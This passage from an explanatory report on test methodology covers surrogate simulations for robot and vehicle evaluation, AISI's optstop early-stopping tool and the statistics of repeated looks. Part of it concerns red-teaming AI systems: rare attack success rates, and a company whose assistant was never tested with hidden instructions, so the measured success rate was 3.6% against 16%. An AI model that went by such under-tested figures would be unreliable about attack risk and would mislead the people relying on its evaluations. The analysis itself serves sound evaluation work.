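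The surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 costs more than it saves. The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) stresses that a surrogate must be both cheap enough and well enough correlated. By the formula, a surrogate with a correlation of 0.5 saves money only if it costs less than about 7% as much as a physical run. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 39%.

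### Which correlation belongs in the formula?

RoboWorld's 0.989 compares the average scores of different policies, so it can't be used in this formula, which requires the correlation between individual runs of one policy. If one policy succeeds in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, both in reality and in simulation, the simulator ranks them correctly. But if the simulated robot fails in different scenarios from the real one, the correlation within each policy could be zero, and the simulator would then save no physical runs.

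Measured correlations between individual real and simulated runs vary widely. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how close real cars came to another vehicle while passing through intersections. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.995. With 138 physical runs and 781 extra simulations, they estimated the average as precisely as 807 physical runs would have alone. The simulator had rebuilt each scene from recordings of the drive, which helps explain the close match.

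They also tested how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation there was 0.07, and the simulator saved almost nothing. A program that learned to correct the simulated results raised the correlation to 0.62. But training it took 50 of the 200 physical runs, so the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With a correlation of 0.72, they saved just over 25% of physical trials, compared with the roughly 48% the formula predicts. The formula probably overestimates the saving here because it minimises variance, while they calculated cautious intervals with a guaranteed error rate. They also took the simulated scores at face value ($\beta=1$) instead of choosing the best $\beta$.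 In their checks, intervals from a method that chooses $\beta$ could miss the true value too often.

In a second experiment, a more general policy started from four positions and the correlation was 0.59. Without the hardest position, it dropped to −0.05 and the savings disappeared, even though the robot, policy and simulator were the same. The correlation therefore depends on the scenarios tested. A tester who measures 0.9 in routine driving can't assume 0.9 under attack, and has to run some of the attacks physically to find out.

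Rare failures make this harder. Suppose a vehicle fails in 1% of runs, both in reality and in simulation, and the simulator catches half of the real failures. The correlation is then about 0.5, which saves only a quarter of the physical runs. The tester needs some real failures to measure that correlation, but 100 physical runs would produce only one on average. If they produce none, the formula doesn't help and the tester has to use the rule of three. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates average performance and that testers also need to study rare, severe failures.

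The formula also assumes that the tester picks scenarios at random. A search like that of Tuncali and colleagues targets dangerous ones, so its results can't be included in the average without adjustment. A test programme needs a search to find failures and a random sample to estimate how often they happen.

Cutting physical runs reduces wear, but perhaps not in proportion. If the tester keeps physical runs mainly to confirm the worst simulated crashes, the remaining runs are the most violent, and in the fatigue model a few heavy loads can cause most of the damage.

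### Stopping when the answer is precise enough

Most testers fix the number of runs in advance, even though some answers become clear much sooner than others. AISI's optstop, a free tool for testing language models, checks results as they come in and stops the test when the estimate is precise enough.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how optstop decides when to end testing. After each batch of results, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and some starting assumptions. In tests of the tool, it stopped when the interval was less than five percentage points wide. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. It applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks, so it can drop a task that a model always solves and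 continue with one that the model solves half the time.

Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. In a simple version of the calculation, the interval is narrow enough to stop after 68 straight failures, which would happen about half the time. The tester would then report a success rate near zero. To reduce this risk, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width when the estimated rate is below 1%. In this example, the attack would then have to fail about 350 times in a row before testing stopped, which happens only 3% of the time.

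Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, each with about 2,000 planned trials. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials. Stopping early would have changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most. AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests that new users first try the tool on a completed test. They can then use "shadow mode", as Pilditch did, before letting the tool stop a live test. In shadow mode, the full test runs and the tool only records when it would have stopped.

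The nine tests used public questions in subjects such as mathematics and writing, and none involved an attacker. They also had enough trials that many could be skipped, unlike a cyber range with 12 runs. For a success rate near 50%, a tester would need about 1,900 independent runs to get a 97% interval five percentage points wide.

The method assumes that results come in random order and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. These assumptions don't hold when an attacker learns from each failure or a drone's battery weakens during the test. The results might look settled just before the attacker finds a way in.

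### Why repeated looks need a corrected method

Checking results repeatedly can mislead a tester who uses ordinary statistics. If the tester looks only once, a standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a false difference between two equally good defences. If the tester looks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, the error rate is about 19%. With 100 looks, it is about 37%. The rate rises because chance produces a temporary gap sooner or later, and the tester stops when it appears.

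The same thing can happen with the rule of three. Suppose a red team's attack works 10% of the time. The chance that its first 30 attempts all fail is about 4%, so 30 straight failures would be fairly good evidence of a stronger defence. But if the developer restarts the count after each success and can make up to 300 attempts, the chance of 30 failures in a row at some point is about 75%.

One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each look. With ten looks, a threshold of about 1% at each keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Other methods allow any number of looks but require stronger evidence before stopping. The tester has to choose the rule in advance, because a correction for ten looks doesn't cover an eleventh.

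Pilditch instead defends optstop on the grounds that, in Bayesian statistics, the conclusion depends on the data and the starting assumptions, not on why the tester stopped. The rule also stops when an interval is narrow, whichever answer it supports, so it leaves less room for wishful thinking than stopping at the first good result. But this doesn't guarantee how often the interval will contain the true value over many tests. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained it 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the shortfall to small samples, and it may have nothing to do with stopping early. Either way, a regulator who needs a fixed error rate should ask for a method that guarantees one.

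### None of this repairs a wrong adversary

The company that forgot to test its AI assistant with hidden instructions measured a success rate of 3.6% instead of 16%. Optstop would have produced the same figure sooner and for less money, and a perfect simulation of the assistant would also have produced it.

A search can't find an attack that the simulator doesn't include. The program used by Tuncali and colleagues could change the fog and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, but it had no setting for someone who shines a laser into the camera or sends false position signals, so more simulations wouldn't have produced these attacks. Somebody has to think of a new attack, build it into the simulator and stage it physically a few times, because the earlier correlation between simulated and physical results may not hold for it.

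Cutting a programme from 100 physical runs to 20, at \$10,000 each, frees about \$800,000. A manager could spend part of that on people who know how real attackers behave, and part on physical tests of attacks that the simulator doesn't yet include.
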